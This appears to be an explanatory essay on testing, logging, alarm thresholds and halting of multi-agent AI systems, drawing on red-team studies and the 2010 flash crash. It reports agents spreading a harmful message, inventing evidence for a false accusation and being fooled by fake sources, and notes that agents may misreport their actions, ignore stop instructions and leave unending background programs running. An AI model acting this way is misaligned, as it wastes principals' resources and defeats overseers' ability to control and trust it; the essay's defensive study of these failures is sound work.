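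Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger test on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents had a forum, private messages, a marketplace and money to spend. Software activated them every few minutes, and they had weeks of history before the testers began their attacks.

The testers found that a harmful message could spread from agent to agent without further help. In one group, it reached all six agents and circulated for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the expense of the agents' principals. A false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence for it. An attacker could also pose as several independent sources, so an agent that checked a claim with others was still deceived. When a request passed through an intermediary, its target could no longer see where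 it came from. However, a few agents began to warn the rest, and others later used similar language to refuse attacks that had worked before.

Microsoft Research claims that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce these patterns. That is true of the spreading, but testing a single agent could show whether it obeys a stranger's message, which is how the spreading starts. Microsoft's multi-agent test included no ordinary conflicts between honest agents and no outside service, and the report gives no success rates. The models tested ranged from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, so current models may behave differently.

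Agents can also produce bad results together when nobody attacks them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which assistants shopped for customers and other agents sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's score was

value × fit − price.

Fit was 1 if the purchase included everything the customer required and 0 otherwise, and the value was twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs 20 on average, so the value is 40. Buying the meal for 18 scores 22 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and −18 if it doesn't.

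When the assistants received the three best businesses for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. When the assistants searched for themselves, longer lists of results made their choices worse. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The assistants also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and market. A business would therefore gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in one market GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of only 4.5. A test with one assistant and one business could not have revealed this bias, because there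 would have been no second offer.

Nothing in this market changed from one purchase to the next, so agents couldn't learn from experience. The market had no human participants and no real data, and its score measures how well customers did, not whether agents obstructed each other. An operator can learn little from any of the three studies about how its agents handle incompatible instructions, or a service that didn't expect agents, so it has to test this itself.

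### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop completes 300 test runs without a conflict. If the true chance of a conflict in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)^n.

With *p* = 1 percent and *n* = 300, the chance of seeing no conflicts is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A rate of 1 percent or more would therefore have produced at least one conflict more than 95 percent of the time, so the shop can rule out such rates with 95 percent confidence. But it can't rule out a rate just below 1 percent, which would mean almost 100 conflicts a day if its agents do 10,000 runs a day.

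If *n* test runs produce no conflicts, the true conflict rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to one conflict a day. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and even if all five runs were clean, the conflict rate could still be as high as 45 percent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the shop's 300 runs are 30 situations repeated ten times each, and a situation either always causes a conflict or never does, the shop has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 10 percent.

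The shop can get more out of 300 test runs by making two agents edit the same product at the same time in every one. Suppose such overlaps happen in only 1 percent of real runs. If no conflicts appear in the tests, that puts the conflict rate at no more than 1 percent of overlaps, or 0.01 percent of all real runs, which is one a day. But this limit covers only conflicts that come from simultaneous edits, and the shop has to know how common the overlaps are to calculate it.

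Few operators will test enough to rule out rare conflicts, so it makes sense to release agents gradually. If 1 percent of runs cause a conflict, 100 real runs a day will produce about one conflict a day, which a person can investigate. But a gradual start won't reveal problems that only arise with many agents, such as a flooded server, so the operator should add agents in steps and watch the same measures at each step.

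### Logs that show who did what

To use these measures on a live system, an operator needs a log that ties every action to an agent and its principal. It should record what the agent read as well as what it changed. For example:

| Time | Agent | Acting for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Pricing | Shop's owner | Reads the kettle's record, version 12 |
| 10:02:40 | Stock | Purchasing manager | Takes the kettle off sale, creating version 13 |
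| 10:03:10 | Pricing | Shop's owner | Saves the whole record, based on version 12 |

Anyone who reads this can see that the pricing agent put the kettle back on sale by accident. Someone who had only a log of changes would see two agents disagreeing about the kettle, and might conclude that their instructions were incompatible.

The shared system should write the log, because an agent could leave out or misreport its own actions. Without a log, even careful observers get things wrong. An early version of *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, stated that two agents had kept a pointless conversation going for at least nine days. The later version, which links to the raw logs, gives the duration as about one hour.

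Logs are harder to use when the agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that the causes of a failure may be spread across boundaries, so that no single party can see them all. Microsoft Research recommends tracing activity across agents and recording where information came from. One way is to give each instruction an identifier that every resulting message and action must carry. If Ana's assistant asks a second agent to change the booking, the restaurant can then trace the change back to Ana's instruction. The organisations also need to synchronise their clocks to tell which action came first.

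### Setting alarms

A lower alarm threshold on any of these measures catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the shop's agents make 500 changes an hour, and others normally undo 5 of them. If reversals happen independently, an alarm set at 10 reversals an hour would go off by chance about once every 31 hours, and one set at 15 about once every six months.

The higher threshold is slower to detect real trouble. If the rate of reversals doubles to 10 an hour, an alarm set at 10 will take about two hours on average to go off, and an alarm set at 15 will take about 12 hours.

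The shop can use both. At 10 reversals, its software could slow the agents down and notify someone, which does little harm if the alarm is false. At 15, it could halt them. An irreversible effect on an outsider should set off an alarm the first time it happens, because further ones would harm more people.

### Slowing every agent at once

All the agents' requests to the shop's software can pass through one gateway, a program that counts and forwards them. If an alarm goes off, the gateway can slow the agents from a combined 60 changes a minute to 6. A fault that would have made 600 wrong changes in ten minutes then makes 60, and staff have more time to find it.

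When an operator slows agents down, the limit should usually apply to all of them. If two agents are in a dispute and the operator slows only one, the other wins because it is faster. And if several copies of a model share a fault, slowing only the copy that showed it first leaves the others free to repeat it.

In the Microsoft test, the message stopped spreading only when the agents reached their action limits. By then, it had used up many of the actions they could have taken on their principals' tasks. Microsoft Research therefore also suggests limiting how many times agents may forward a message. If every agent forwards a message to two new ones, it reaches 14 agents after three steps and 2,046 after ten, so even a generous limit helps a lot.

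### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have experience halting automated systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes, and the Dow Jones index was briefly about 9 percent below the previous day's close. Most prices recovered within half an hour.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash that September. By their account, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already falling. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought these contracts and sold them on to each other, which raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. In one 14-second period, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only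 about 200 to their holdings.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few moments before.

Researchers still dispute how much the one selling program mattered, and the timing of the recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it. But five seconds was enough for other traders to reconsider, and the pause made little difference to anyone who wanted to trade that day. Pauses for AI agents would have to be longer, because agents may need minutes to reread their data and replan.

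A market-wide halt already existed in 2010, but its lowest threshold was a fall of 10 percent, so it never took effect. The SEC soon approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013, exchanges began replacing these pauses with a rule that first blocks trades too far from the recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price is still at the limit 15 seconds later. They also lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt to 7 percent.

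#### False alarms

False alarms soon began to trigger pauses. In June 2010, a few mistaken trades paused trading in The Washington Post Company's shares. On the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some of these probably made the turbulence worse, because traders can't easily value a fund if they can't trade what it holds.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The rule closed the market on its first day, and again three days later within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended it. Many investors had probably rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

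Agents with deadlines might react the same way if they can see that a halt is close. An operator can reduce this risk by hiding the current alarm level from the agents and letting each one keep its place in any queue during a halt.

People can raise false alarms too. In *Agents of Chaos*, the owner of two agents thought they were stuck in an endless conversation, panicked and shut one of them down. Someone had actually been prompting them every few messages, which the owner would have seen by checking the log.

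Even so, an operator should accept some false alarms. Suppose a ten-minute halt costs the shop 50 in delayed sales, and an unchecked conflict would cost 2,000. Halting is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 40 alarms is real. The balance would differ for agents that run a hospital's appointments, where a halt could harm patients.

#### Stopping halfway through a task

A stock exchange can stop between trades and leave each one complete, but an agent may be in the middle of a task with many steps. If the shop halts the support agent after it pays a refund but before it records the payment, the agent may pay again when it resumes.

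For most alarms, the agents should therefore take on no new tasks and continue only to the next safe stopping point, which the operator has to define in advance, for example "after recording the refund". If the agents are doing serious harm, it makes sense to halt them immediately, but the operator then has to check every unfinished task and may have to undo some completed steps with the prepared reversals described earlier.

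Whichever kind of halt the operator uses, the gateway should enforce it by refusing the agents' requests, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. The halt also has to cover programs the agents have started. Shapira and colleagues report that agents answered routine requests by creating background programs with no end condition, which would keep running after their agent had stopped. Stopped agents may also still hold locks, so those locks should expire or pass to a member of staff.

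If 80 stopped agents restart at the same moment, they can flood the server again, so each should wait a random amount of time first. They should also reread everything they rely on, because staff may have changed it while the agents were stopped.

### Who can order a halt

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. A company that runs every agent can halt them all. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, none of them can stop the others' agents, so the rules should let the platform do it and specify when. The open internet has no central authority, and the available controls depend increasingly on shared infrastructure and collective action.

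A small gym or shop can stop agents from using its own service, but it can't stop them from moving on to the next one. Stock exchanges had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The trading pauses introduced afterwards applied on every American exchange at once, which was possible because the exchanges all answered to the same regulator.
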